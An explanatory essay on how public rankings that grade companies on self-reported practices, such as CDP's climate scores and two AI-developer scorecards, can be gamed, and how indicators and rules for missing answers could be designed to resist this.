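# Designing public rankings of companies that resist gaming when the companies report their own practices

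## How these rankings work and how companies game them

In a public ranking of companies, an outside organisation judges a number of firms on the same questions and publishes a grade for each. Some rankings use figures that anyone can look up, such as sales. Others grade internal practices, such as how a manufacturer counts its carbon emissions or whether an AI developer lets outsiders test a model before release. Outsiders see little of these practices, so the organisation has to ask the company about them or read what the company has chosen to publish. Both kinds of information are called self-reported disclosure, and they mean that a company that wants a better grade also supplies most of the evidence for it. Some companies respond by improving their practices, while others game the ranking by finding ways to raise their score without changing what they do.

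The largest ranking of this kind is CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects environmental data from companies and grades them from A to D- on climate change, forests and water. CDP reports that in 2025 more than 22,100 companies disclosed data, it scored nearly 20,000, and 899 made its A List by earning an A in at least one theme. In the next edition, published in early December 2026, 1,032 companies earned at least one A, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *CDP:s A-lista* (2026). Sources disagree on how many companies CDP scored that year. ECO's *Onze empresas portuguesas distinguidas em ranking de desempenho climático* (2026) gives more than 20,000, while Steelcase (2026), an office-furniture maker announcing its first A, gives more than 17,000. Both put the top group at 6% of the total. The lower figure is more likely, since 1,032 is about 6% of 17,000 but only 5% of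 20,000.

In the same week, CDP completed its conversion into a for-profit company and its charitable work passed to a new CDP Foundation, Holder (2026) reported on 1 December in *CDP formally splits into separate charitable and commercial entities*. The investment firm Permira backs the company, as CDP (2026) had announced in June.

Two smaller rankings cover AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, from July 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is one scored question or criterion, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. A panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute publishes two editions a year,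 but in early December 2026 its home page still listed the summer edition.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is narrower. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, only on how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition is the third, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) calls the index an annual effort. That edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. CRFM gives the average as 41, and Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives it as 40. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented these scores as the latest on 13 October.

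### From answer to grade

Suppose a pump manufacturer filling in CDP's full climate questionnaire is asked whether an outside auditor checked its emissions figures. It answers yes and gives details. To receive a score in 2026, it had to submit its response by 16 September. According to CDP's guidance for companies, CDP and its accredited partners then score the response against a public methodology that sets out the points available for each question. They score only the response itself, not links or attachments, unless the methodology makes an exception, so a newspaper report that contradicts the company's answer does not affect the score.

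CDP scores companies at four levels. At the Disclosure level (D- and D), a company earns points for answering in full, even when the answer is unflattering. Awareness (C- and C) requires some understanding of how environmental issues relate to the business, Management (B- and B) requires evidence of action, and Leadership (A- and A) requires best practice. At the upper two levels, CDP also applies weights, which are the shares of the total score that each indicator or group of indicators contributes. To use invented numbers, suppose the auditing question is in a category worth 10% of the total, and the firm earns six of the category's eight points. The category then adds 7.5 points out of 100, and one more point in it would add 1.25. One more point out of eight in a category worth 4% would add only 0.5. CDP publishes its weights, so a company can see where an extra hour of drafting would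 raise its score most.

To move up a level, a company must reach a minimum score, the threshold, and meet all of the level's essential criteria. A high score doesn't make up for missing one. Let s_j be the company's score at level j, t_j the threshold at that level, and e_j = 1 when the company meets all the level's essential criteria. The company reaches level k only if s_j ≥ t_j and e_j = 1 for every level j from 1 to k. A pump maker that collects nearly all the Management points but misses one essential Management criterion therefore stays in the C range.

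Each company sees its result first, in the week of 30 November, along with category scores and, where CDP has them, sector and regional averages. Later that week CDP publishes the grades of companies with a public score. A company that was asked to respond but sent nothing appears as "Did not disclose". A company can appeal its grade, and CDP leaves it off the public page during the appeal. The Portuguese retailer Sonae MC told ECO that it was missing from the December 2026 list for this reason. The answers behind the grades are harder to access. Until the end of 2024, anyone with a login could read a limited number of public responses. CDP states that journalists must now apply to its media team, and that readers who are neither customers nor past disclosers need a data licence.

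For the AI Safety Index, the institute gathered public material up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered. The reviewers then read the evidence and graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US college scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averaged them. The published results show that it rounds down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3), although a B- (2.7) was closer. The institute publishes its evidence and the survey answers in appendices but keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

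For Stanford's ranking, a company writes a report on the 100 indicators, and the research team scores it. The team had to compile the report itself for six of the 13 companies, and it used an AI agent to look for material that the researchers had missed. Each company gets a score out of 100, not a letter grade, so there are no bands (ranges of scores published as one grade).

### What a better grade is worth

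Investors are the audience that CDP mentions most. In 2025, according to CDP Turkey, 640 investors with portfolios of $127 trillion requested data through CDP, and more than 270 large buyers asked about 45,000 of their suppliers to disclose. The $127 trillion is the total those investors manage, so it doesn't show how much money moves when a grade changes. The buyers' requests probably put more pressure on an individual firm, since a supplier that ignores one is ignoring a customer. India's securities regulator takes such grades seriously, so to comply with the regulator's rules on credit rating agencies, CDP forbids listed Indian companies to share their scores within the country.

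Rankings also bring companies publicity. Steelcase issued a press release about its A grade. Newspapers report losses as readily as gains. Miljö & Utveckling named Saab as the only Swedish company to have dropped off the list, after its climate grade fell from A to B. ECO asked the energy company EDP why it was no longer on the list and had no reply by publication. AI rankings get similar coverage. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) led with Anthropic's first place in the July results.

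Legislators and business customers use the AI scorecards for different purposes. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* listed policymakers among the people who lack information when models are opaque, and Stanford University presented the low 2025 scores as a reason for governments to intervene. Exame suggested that customers turn the indicators into questions for suppliers. A law firm that wants software to summarise contracts, for example, could start by asking how the supplier stores the documents. An engineer with offers from two AI companies can also look up both, though it is unclear how many do.

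### The forms of gaming

The most direct method is to make a false claim. For example, the pump manufacturer could say that an auditor checked its emissions when nobody did. Because CDP scores only the response, the false claim earns the same points as a true one unless the question requires proof. This is also the riskiest method, since a single employee or lawsuit can expose it.

In selective disclosure, a company reports true, favourable facts and leaves out the rest. In all three editions of the Stanford index, developers have scored poorly on disclosure about their training data, including its copyright status and the personal information in it. Six of the 13 companies in 2025, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Some of these omissions may be ordinary trade secrecy, but readers cannot tell from the score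 whether a company is protecting a design or hiding a problem.

Some companies publish policies that they don't fully follow. The AI Safety Index has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the institute found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A questionnaire that asked only for the document would have missed this. A company can also earn credit for a pledge in the year it makes it, even if it has to do little until later to keep it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models came near certain danger thresholds.

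A company can also choose what the grade will cover. The Index's risk assessment domain covers each developer's current flagship model, so a developer could test that model thoroughly and its others hardly at all without losing anything there. CDP's A List admits a company with an A in any one of three themes. Electrolux kept its place in 2026 although its climate grade slipped from A to A-, because its water grade was now an A. Nothing suggests that Electrolux planned this, but the rule lets a company work on whichever theme is easiest. Small and medium-sized firms have a separate questionnaire without essential criteria, which almost 11,000 companies used in 2025, according to CDP's *From Preparation to Progress* (2026). Since 2026 it has carried its own climate A, which 233 firms received. CDP warns that this A is not equivalent to the full one, but a customer who reads "A from CDP" on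 a brochure is unlikely to know that.

Letter grades give companies a reason to improve just enough to reach the next threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI's average was 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, the grade it had held the winter before. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, and the domains count equally, the panel gave OpenAI 42 grades, and raising about three of them by one step would have closed the gap. A company in that position has reason to look for the three easiest steps, but the letter grade gives it no reason to take a fourth. There is no sign that OpenAI works like this, and a panel whose members set their own weights is hard to game this way. CDP's thresholds are public and the same for every company that fills in the same questionnaire, so companies can much more easily work out how much they need to improve. When many companies aim just past a threshold,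 an unusually large number of them score just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

Finally, a company that expects a bad grade can stop taking part. In 2024, 74% of the developers that the Stanford team contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Mistral and Anthropic were among those that wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the steepest drop of all, while Anthropic's fell by fewer than ten. How far a company's score falls after it withdraws seems to depend on what it has already published elsewhere. Not every refusal is gaming, since a company may be short of staff or object to the index.

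### When a better score means better conduct

CDP describes its methodology as a roadmap to best practice and revises it every year with the stated aim of changing how companies behave. A company that uses the roadmap only to rewrite its answers may raise its score by as much as one that cuts its emissions, which is the response CDP hopes for.

The reasons companies gave for their new CDP grades in December 2026 show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a better grade reflects better environmental performance. Recipharm, a drug manufacturer, rose from B to A on climate and attributed this to lower emissions from its own operations, partly from switching to renewable electricity, Miljö & Utveckling reports. Corticeira Amorim, a Portuguese cork producer, got its first climate A and credited, among other things, progress on its decarbonisation plan, according to ECO. Lower emissions are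 an improvement in performance, whereas a better plan may or may not lead to one. Both explanations come from the companies themselves. CDP says its grade reflects the quality and maturity of disclosure, not absolute environmental performance. Few companies get the top grade. Sustainability Online's *Small group taking the lead on environmental stewardship* (2026) reports that 5% of the companies assessed got an A for climate and a quarter got a C or D.

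The Stanford index is a special case because it measures disclosure itself. A developer that publishes more has therefore improved, unless what it publishes is empty. To guard against empty disclosures, the team made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Harder indicators, newly added companies with low scores, fewer company-written reports and companies becoming less open could all have contributed to the fall, but the average alone does not show how much each mattered.

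*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) provides better evidence that ratings can change conduct. It examined the environmental ratings that KLD, a research firm serving socially minded investors, gave to several hundred American companies. KLD had widened its coverage, so some firms were rated for the first time without choosing to be. The study then tracked the toxic emissions that the firms reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Firms that started with a poor rating later improved more than other firms. The difference came mainly from heavily regulated industries and from firms that still had cheap improvements to make.

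The study's strength is that it measured conduct separately from the rating, so firms could not have produced the result just by improving what they told KLD. Firms also reported their own emissions, but to a regulator that could punish false figures. The finding applies only partly to CDP and the AI scorecards. KLD's analysts compiled ratings from a range of sources rather than just grading a company's own answers, so a poorly rated firm had fewer ways to raise its rating without improving its conduct. When a firm is graded on its own answers, changing those answers is easier than changing its conduct, and the embarrassment of a bad grade can lead it to do either.

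### Fixed rules and expert judgement

CDP has less than eleven weeks between its deadline and the release of scores, and in 2025 it had nearly 20,000 companies to grade. At that volume, fixed rules are the only practical method. Under fixed rules, two companies with the same answers get the same points, and a company that finds a mistake can point to the rule and appeal. But a company, or a consultant it hires, can also work out how many points each sentence will earn before submitting it.

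The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, so a panel can read all 333 entries. Reviewers can compare a company's record with its policy, as they did with Meta, and a company cannot easily target the weights because the seven reviewers apply their own, unwritten ones. However, a company with a D+ cannot know exactly what would earn it a C, and outsiders cannot recompute the grade. A change of panel could also change the grades even if the companies changed nothing. The Stanford index falls between these two approaches. Its research team applies fixed indicators to 13 companies, making 1,300 decisions in all.

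An analyst can look for gaming in CDP's thousands of scores by checking whether they bunch above a threshold, but nine companies are too few for this test. However, each of the nine is prominent enough that reporters and former employees can contradict its claims. With so few companies, the institute can also gather evidence itself. It used public material to grade the four that didn't answer its survey, whereas CDP gives no grade to a company that sends it nothing.

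## Writing indicators that are hard to satisfy on paper

Fixed rules and expert panels both grade only what the indicators cover, and some indicators are much easier to satisfy than others. Suppose a ranking's designers want to know whether the pump manufacturer is cutting its emissions. They could ask whether the company has promised to cut them, whether it has a written plan, whether it has carried out any of the plan, or how far its emissions have fallen. A press officer can write the promise in an afternoon, and a consultant can write the plan in a few weeks. Evidence that the company has applied the plan, such as the invoice for an electric furnace and the date it went into service, is hard to produce without buying the furnace. A fall in emissions usually costs the most, though a company can also lower its reported emissions by selling its foundry and buying castings from a supplier.

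### Which questions separate companies

A designer should compare how hard an indicator is to answer well for a company that has the practice and for one that doesn't. Let v be the value of the point to either company, h the effort and risk of answering for the company that has the practice, and f the effort and risk of giving an equally good answer without it. The indicator separates the two when h < v < f. If it asks for a promise, both companies can make one with almost no effort or risk, so both do. If it asks for the invoice for a furnace, the company that bought one spends an hour looking for the invoice, while the other would have to forge it and risk exposure.

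In the Stanford index, fewer companies met the indicators as they became harder to satisfy on paper. Xiong and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index listed the safeguards they add to a model in the later stages of its training. Five said which risk each safeguard addresses, three published tests of whether the safeguards work, and none published enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. An index that required only the list would have given DeepSeek the same mark as Anthropic, which published test results. Some of the other companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

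Questions that companies can satisfy on paper still have uses. In a new field there may be little practice to inspect, and a promise at least gives critics something to quote when a company breaks it. Employees can invoke a written policy in a dispute with a manager. Asking for a document can also prompt a company to publish it. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed their measures, some of them for the first time in response to the index's questions.

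Readers learn less from a written policy once the law requires it. According to the Future of Life Institute, California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An indicator that gives a point for such a channel in California mostly measures whether the company obeys the law, so it should require more than the legal minimum.

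Measured outcomes are the hardest to fake, but they can still mislead. The pump maker's emissions fall when it has few orders and rise when business is good. Outcomes also arrive late. A developer whose models have never caused a disaster may be careful or lucky, and when disasters are rare, a few years without one aren't enough to show which. For many practices, the best thing to ask for is therefore dated evidence of use, which exists soon after a company acts and is hard to supply if it hasn't acted.

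### How CDP turns answers into points

CDP can't collect and read invoices from 20,000 companies, so it needs rules that a trained scorer can apply quickly. CDP's (2024) guide for that year's full questionnaire describes several. Each rule solves a real problem but also gives companies a new way to earn points.

Some CDP questions give a company points for every table cell it completes. This makes sense at the Disclosure level, since an investor learns nothing from a blank cell. But CDP doesn't verify the figures, so a rough guess can earn the same points as a meter reading, which gives a company short of time a reason to guess.

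Other questions award points for the share of reported rows that are complete, and the company chooses which rows to report. Suppose the pump manufacturer has four factories, with full figures for three and half the figures for the fourth, and the question is worth four points. The company gets 3.5 points if the rule gives partial credit for a half-finished row, or 3 if only complete rows count. If it leaves out the fourth factory, it has completed three rows out of three and gets all 4 points, so a rule meant to encourage complete reporting rewards the company for leaving a factory out.

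CDP compares some answers with others in the same response, which catches a company that mentions the fourth factory elsewhere but not one that leaves it out everywhere. The remedy is to take the number of rows from a source that the company can't adjust to suit its response, such as the list of sites in its annual accounts.

For questions where one description of an action, process or target is enough, CDP scores only the best row. Weaker rows can't lower a company's score, so it has no reason to hide them, but it does have a reason to put all its effort into one showcase. The pump maker can describe a fine heat-recovery project at one factory and earn full points while the other three burn oil. Asking what share of total emissions the project covers would reveal this. A ranking could also score a row picked at random after the deadline, so that the company would have to take care over every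 row.

At CDP's Management and Leadership levels, some points depend on written answers, which must give a clear rationale, an explanation or an example with dates. CDP doesn't accept a bare statement that something is irrelevant to the business, but it accepts a mining company's explanation that it uses municipal water only in its offices, in amounts that are tiny compared with what its mines draw directly. Copied text earns points only if it makes sense where it appears and contains the details requested. That rule has less force now that a chatbot can tailor a paragraph to ten questions in a minute, a task that used to take an employee a day.

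The requirement for a dated example is the best of these rules, because CDP wants the example to show that a company acts on the processes and commitments it describes. However, the guide's definition of an action includes targets and commitments that the company has set. "In March 2024 the board adopted a target of halving emissions by 2035" would therefore satisfy the rule, although it shows only that the board set a target. To show that the company acts on its commitments, the example would have to describe something the company has finished and the result.

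### Whether companies follow the points

Companies seem to tailor their reports to the scoring rules. In *The influence of strategic disclosure on corporate climate performance ratings*, Callery (2023) used CDP data to examine how companies' choices about what to disclose affect their ratings. Strategic disclosure was widespread and raised ratings, particularly when companies disclosed forward-looking information, meaning what they planned or expected. Nobody can yet check such statements against what the company did.

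In another study, Callery rebuilt CDP's scoring method and could then see how much each part of a response was worth. Companies put more effort into the parts that were worth more, and they changed what they disclosed when CDP changed the values. The second finding is more telling, because a company that simply reported its practices would have no reason to change its answer when a question became worth more, unless it had also changed the practice. Higher ratings did not, on average, go with better performance on carbon emissions, so the study gives customers no reason to treat an A as a sign of low emissions. CDP could fairly reply that it doesn't claim to grade absolute performance and that good management may take years to show up in emissions.

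An earlier study supports the same conclusion. *Climate change disclosure ratings* (Bui, Chelli and Houqe, 2021) analysed 1,848 firm-years (one firm-year is one company in one year) of responses to CDP between 2011 and 2015. Companies with poor ratings later improved their disclosure scores but were not inclined to cut their emissions. The poorly rated firms that Chatterji and Toffel studied did cut their toxic emissions, but their raters used many sources. We would expect this difference if companies improve whatever the rater looks at. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two studies cover different years, companies and pollutants, and CDP has rewritten its questionnaire since 2015.

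The same pattern appears outside CDP. *Do firms care about ESG ratings* (2024) followed companies after Refinitiv, a data provider, changed how it calculated its environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. Companies whose scores fell because of the change later raised them by introducing sustainability reports, setting up social responsibility committees and taking part in ESG surveys. These are documents and procedures that a company can put in place within a year or so. Companies whose scores rose because of the change already had established disclosures but tended to have higher carbon emissions, though they later reduced their emissions relative to their size. Some of the companies whose scores fell may have started improving before the change, so it was perhaps not the only cause.

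### When a company withdraws a pledge

A company can also change its mind after receiving points for a plan or promise. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling models that could be dangerous, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

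If a 2025 scorecard had given a point for a pledge to pause, Anthropic would have earned it, and that edition would still show the point today. If the 2026 edition gave a point just for having a safety framework, Anthropic would earn that too, because its framework, which is longer than most, still exists. Readers comparing the two scores could not tell that the pledge, the most demanding sentence in the framework, had been removed.

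The AI Safety Index did better because people read the new text. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. Anthropic still received the highest safety framework grade of the nine companies, a B-, and its overall grade was a C+ both before and after the rewrite. Individual reviewers may have lowered their grades because of the change, but those grades are confidential.

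Companies can also keep credit based on outdated evidence that is easy to overlook. Anthropic scores 10 out of 10 on an item about protecting employees who report violations of the company's safety framework. Because the protection covers only violations of that framework, an employee who sees development continue without adequate safeguards may now have no violation to report, yet the score stays at 10. xAI didn't return the 2026 survey, and the institute based its score for the whistleblowing policy on what xAI had said in the previous edition.

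Scorers who credit commitments should therefore record the exact wording, date and conditions of each one, and reread it for every edition. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute notes that these endorsements would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company promised to move first. An indicator for whether a company "supports a pause" would give these endorsements the same credit as a promise to stop alone.

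A company that withdraws a pledge should clearly lose the point it earned for that pledge. Whether to add a penalty is harder to decide. With a penalty, a company that never promised anything would score better than one that kept a promise for two years and then dropped it, so lawyers would advise their clients to promise nothing. Publishing a list of withdrawn pledges, without a further deduction, seems a better compromise because it keeps the withdrawals visible and leaves companies some reason to make pledges.

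### A higher bar and a lower average

Earlier editions of the Stanford team's index gave points for disclosures that the team came to regard as useless. One indicator accepted any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, so a developer could answer that its language model could do "text generation". Xiong and colleagues explain that the 2025 version rules out such vague answers by requiring a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for after the main training run. The team also tightened its test for whether outsiders could repeat an evaluation by requiring developers to publish the code and prompts they used. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new test.

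Some of the changes made the index easier to satisfy. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of training data. A developer that doesn't know how much energy its training used can earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the developer is clear about the restriction. The team reasonably didn't want to punish companies for information they don't control, but a developer could in principle earn the point by signing a confidentiality clause.

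For the first time, the team also gave companies a sample answer for each indicator. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the sample format, and its total score was the highest in the index's history. This is acceptable in a transparency index, because a company that follows the sample still has to publish the facts. In a ranking of conduct, a company could imitate the sample answer without changing its practices.

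Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. The average score fell about 17 points, from 58 to just under 41, partly because the set of companies changed. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22, which accounts for roughly half of the fall. A few more points come from the departure of five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024. Among the companies that stayed, the average fell by only about six points, though IBM gained 31 and Mistral lost 37.

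Those six points reflect changes in both the questions and the companies' conduct. Meta lost 29 points, but because 91 indicators were new or revised, the total doesn't show how many it would have lost on the old questions. Comparing answers to the same question is more informative. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In 2025 neither company disclosed this information. Meta still named the type of chip it trained on but no longer said how many it used. In these cases the companies did become less open, at least about their newest models. But nine unchanged indicators are too few to support a separate score. If the team had also scored the 2025 answers on the old questions, it could have separated the two effects, though it would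 have had to grade everything twice.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that develops and releases open AI models, made a more basic criticism in 2023, arguing that the index distorts the purpose of transparency. The same criticism applies to any index that counts disclosures. Each of Stanford's indicators is worth one point, so publishing an organisation chart counts for as much as evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results. A company that wants a higher total will publish whatever is least awkward to disclose, which may be of little use to anyone.

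Xiong and colleagues partly take this position when they call transparency an instrumental good, meaning that it matters for the other goals it serves. Their stricter wording deals with empty answers, but it can't help when a company gives a precise answer to a question that nobody needed to ask. To avoid that, a designer has to identify who each answer is for, and what decision it would help them make, before writing the indicator.

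### One question rewritten

"The company has a whistleblowing policy" is a typical indicator that a company can satisfy on paper. But an engineer who is thinking of reporting a danger wants to know whether she will keep her job and whether anyone will act on the report.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has three whistleblowing indicators, which cover whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and the company's record. The publication tiers range from nothing to fragments to the full text, and the highest tier also requires figures on reports and outcomes. The institute rates the policy's quality on 29 items drawn largely from international standards, each worth up to 10 points. It judges the company's record on evidence such as retaliation cases and agreements that stop former employees from criticising the company.

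Meta's item scores show how its policy and its record differ. The company scores 10 out of 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits, but 0 on whether it states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't be used to silence safety concerns. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at the company, faces a fine of $50,000 each time she breaks an arbitration order not to promote her memoir or disparage Meta. The company says she violated an agreement she signed when she left.

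Private assurances can also raise a company's quality rating. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, yet it scores 5.6 for quality, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7, largely because of what Google wrote in its survey response.

The table below splits the old question into four levels, using the institute's material and some of its thresholds. A company gets one point for each level it meets, but must meet the lower levels first. Fennel and Marram are invented AI developers.

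| Level | What the company must show | Fennel | Marram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A public statement that staff can raise safety concerns without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Policy | The full text in public, with an anonymous channel, protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework, and a promise not to use confidentiality agreements against people who report | Yes | Yes |
| Use | The number of safety reports in the past year, how quickly the company replied and what it did, plus one finished case with dates | No | Yes |
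| Outcome | An anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months | No | No |
| **Score on the old question** | | **1 of 1** | **1 of 1** |
| **Score on the four levels** | | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

Fennel paid a law firm to write its policy, which runs to 40 pages and covers almost everything on the institute's list, but the company publishes no figures. Marram's policy is six pages long. Last year Marram received 14 safety reports, replied to all of them within a week and acted on four. In one case, an engineer reported in May that a test had been skipped, and Marram delayed a launch until June to run it. In its staff survey, 64% said they could speak without fear, which is below the threshold. The companies tie on the old question. Fennel would probably rank higher if only the documents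 were rated, but Marram ranks higher on the four levels.

Companies could also try to game the new levels. A company could count complaints about the canteen as safety reports, so companies have to break the figures down by subject. A manager could pressure staff before the survey or survey only happy teams, so someone outside the company should run it. A firm with 30 employees may really have received no reports, and describing a single report could identify the person who made it. It could instead show that its staff know about the reporting channel and have tested it.

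Retaliation cases need careful reading. Google's entry in the index lists several disputes with former employees, but a judge dismissed all the claims in one of them. The institute found no public record of disputes at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Their employees may be content, or nobody may have felt able to complain in public. A ranking that simply counted allegations would favour companies whose staff keep quiet.

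None of the nine AI companies would be likely to reach the third level today. All of them score 0 on the Future of Life Institute's item about measuring whether their whistleblowing system works. Large companies in other industries already do part of what the level requires. The institute notes that Volkswagen and Siemens, among others, are open about their internal reporting systems, and some such companies publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

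## Scoring missing answers and refusals

Fennel, the invented developer with the 40-page whistleblowing policy, published no figures on the reports it received. It may have received none, or it may have received fifty and ignored them. The ranking still has to score Fennel, and its rule for missing answers will affect what Fennel does next year. If a blank lowers the score only slightly, the company has a reason to skip every question with an embarrassing answer.

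### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good news and bad news*, argued in 1981 that companies can't hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose pump manufacturers have environmental records spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own record, and customers pay more if the record is better. Before anyone publishes, customers assume that every company is average, a 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. Customers notice that the companies still silent are all below 50, and lower their assumption to 25. Companies above 25 now publish, and the assumption drops to 12.5. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can safely treat silence as a zero.

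The argument only works if companies can't get away with lying, publishing costs nothing, and customers know that the company has the information and all draw the right conclusion from its silence. If any condition fails, some companies can hide their scores. Suppose publishing costs a company 10 points in staff time or lost secrets. If every company below some score k stays silent, customers assume each of them scores k/2. A company exactly at k is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when k − 10 = k/2, so k is 20, and companies below 20 stay silent.

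More companies can hide a bad record when some companies really don't know theirs. Suppose a quarter of the manufacturers, good and bad alike, have never measured their records. Customers can't tell them from companies hiding a bad figure, so they assume the average of the two groups for every silent company. If a share u of companies hasn't measured, that average settles at 100√u / (1 + √u), which is 33 when u is a quarter. Any company that knows its record is below 33 can pass for one that never measured it. The ranking's publisher can make this harder by asking in a separate question whether the company has the figure, because a company hiding one would have to lie.

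### Readers who trust silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

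A minority of trusting readers is enough to make silence worthwhile for low-scoring companies. In the pump example, suppose a quarter of customers assume a score of 50 for any silent company while the rest reason correctly. Every company below 20 is then better off silent, even if publishing is free. Professional investors may be more sceptical than players in a laboratory, but they get little feedback to learn from, since nobody tells them later what a blank answer concealed.

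Companies also seem to lose little by ignoring CDP, since so many do. Even if every company that CDP's *Scores and A Lists* counts as disclosing in 2025 was a supplier responding to a customer, more than half of the roughly 45,000 suppliers that customers had asked did not answer. Some may be too small to have the data, and the count may include some suppliers twice, but it is hard to believe that the rest are all the worst in their industries.

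A VoxEU article concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A ranking can do this by giving a missing answer a low score, so readers don't have to work out what the omission means.

Companies under pressure to answer can also bury bad news in vague or complicated language. *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency* (Fabrizio and Kim, 2019) studies companies that give CDP obscure answers. If a company writes three paragraphs and the scorer can't find the requested fact in them, the scorer should treat the answer as missing. Otherwise, companies will respond to a low score for blanks mainly by writing longer answers.

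### Three rules for a blank

Suppose five pump manufacturers are asked ten questions worth 10 points each. One of them, Brae, leaves three questions blank, and the other four companies answer everything. The ranking could give Brae zero for the blanks, give it the other companies' average points on those questions, or grade it only on the seven it answered. The table shows the score out of 100 and the rank under each rule.

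| Company | Seven questions all answered (of 70) | Three questions Brae skipped (of 30) | Zero | Peer average | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 59 | 19 | 78 (1st) | 78 (1st) | 78 (2nd) |
| Tarn | 56 | 17 | 73 (2nd) | 73 (2nd) | 73 (3rd) |
| Wold | 53 | 13 | 66 (3rd) | 66 (4th) | 66 (4th) |
| Skerry | 49 | 11 | 60 (4th) | 60 (5th) | 60 (5th) |
| Brae | 56 | blank | 56 (5th) | 71 (3rd) | 80 (1st) |

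Brae's seven answers can place it last, third or first, depending on how the ranking scores its blanks. If the ranking leaves out the blanks, Brae beats Holm, even though Holm did better on the seven questions that both answered. Holm's percentage is lower only because it also answered three questions on which every company does badly.

Suppose Brae knows that honest answers to the three questions would earn it 6 points. Under the zero rule, answering would raise its score from 56 to 62 and its rank from fifth to fourth. Answering would lower its score by 9 points under the peer-average rule and by 18 points under the rule that leaves blanks out.

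Filling gaps with an average is reasonable when the gaps are accidental, as when a sensor breaks. But when companies choose what to leave blank, those below the average gain by not answering, and the average rises as they drop out. This is the reverse of the process Grossman and Milgrom described. Skerry, with 11 points on the three questions, would see that a blank earns 15 points and stop answering. The average among the remaining three would be 16.3, so Wold, with 13, would stop too. That would raise the average to 18, and Tarn, with 17, would follow. Only Holm, the best of the five, would still answer, and the other four would all receive its 19 points.

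Zero is therefore the best default score for an unanswered question, but it has drawbacks. A company that has no data gets the same score as one that is hiding its data. Zero is also unfair when a question doesn't apply, such as when a company with no mines is asked about its mines. And a company has no reason to answer if an honest answer would score zero anyway.

### How CDP treats blanks and refusals

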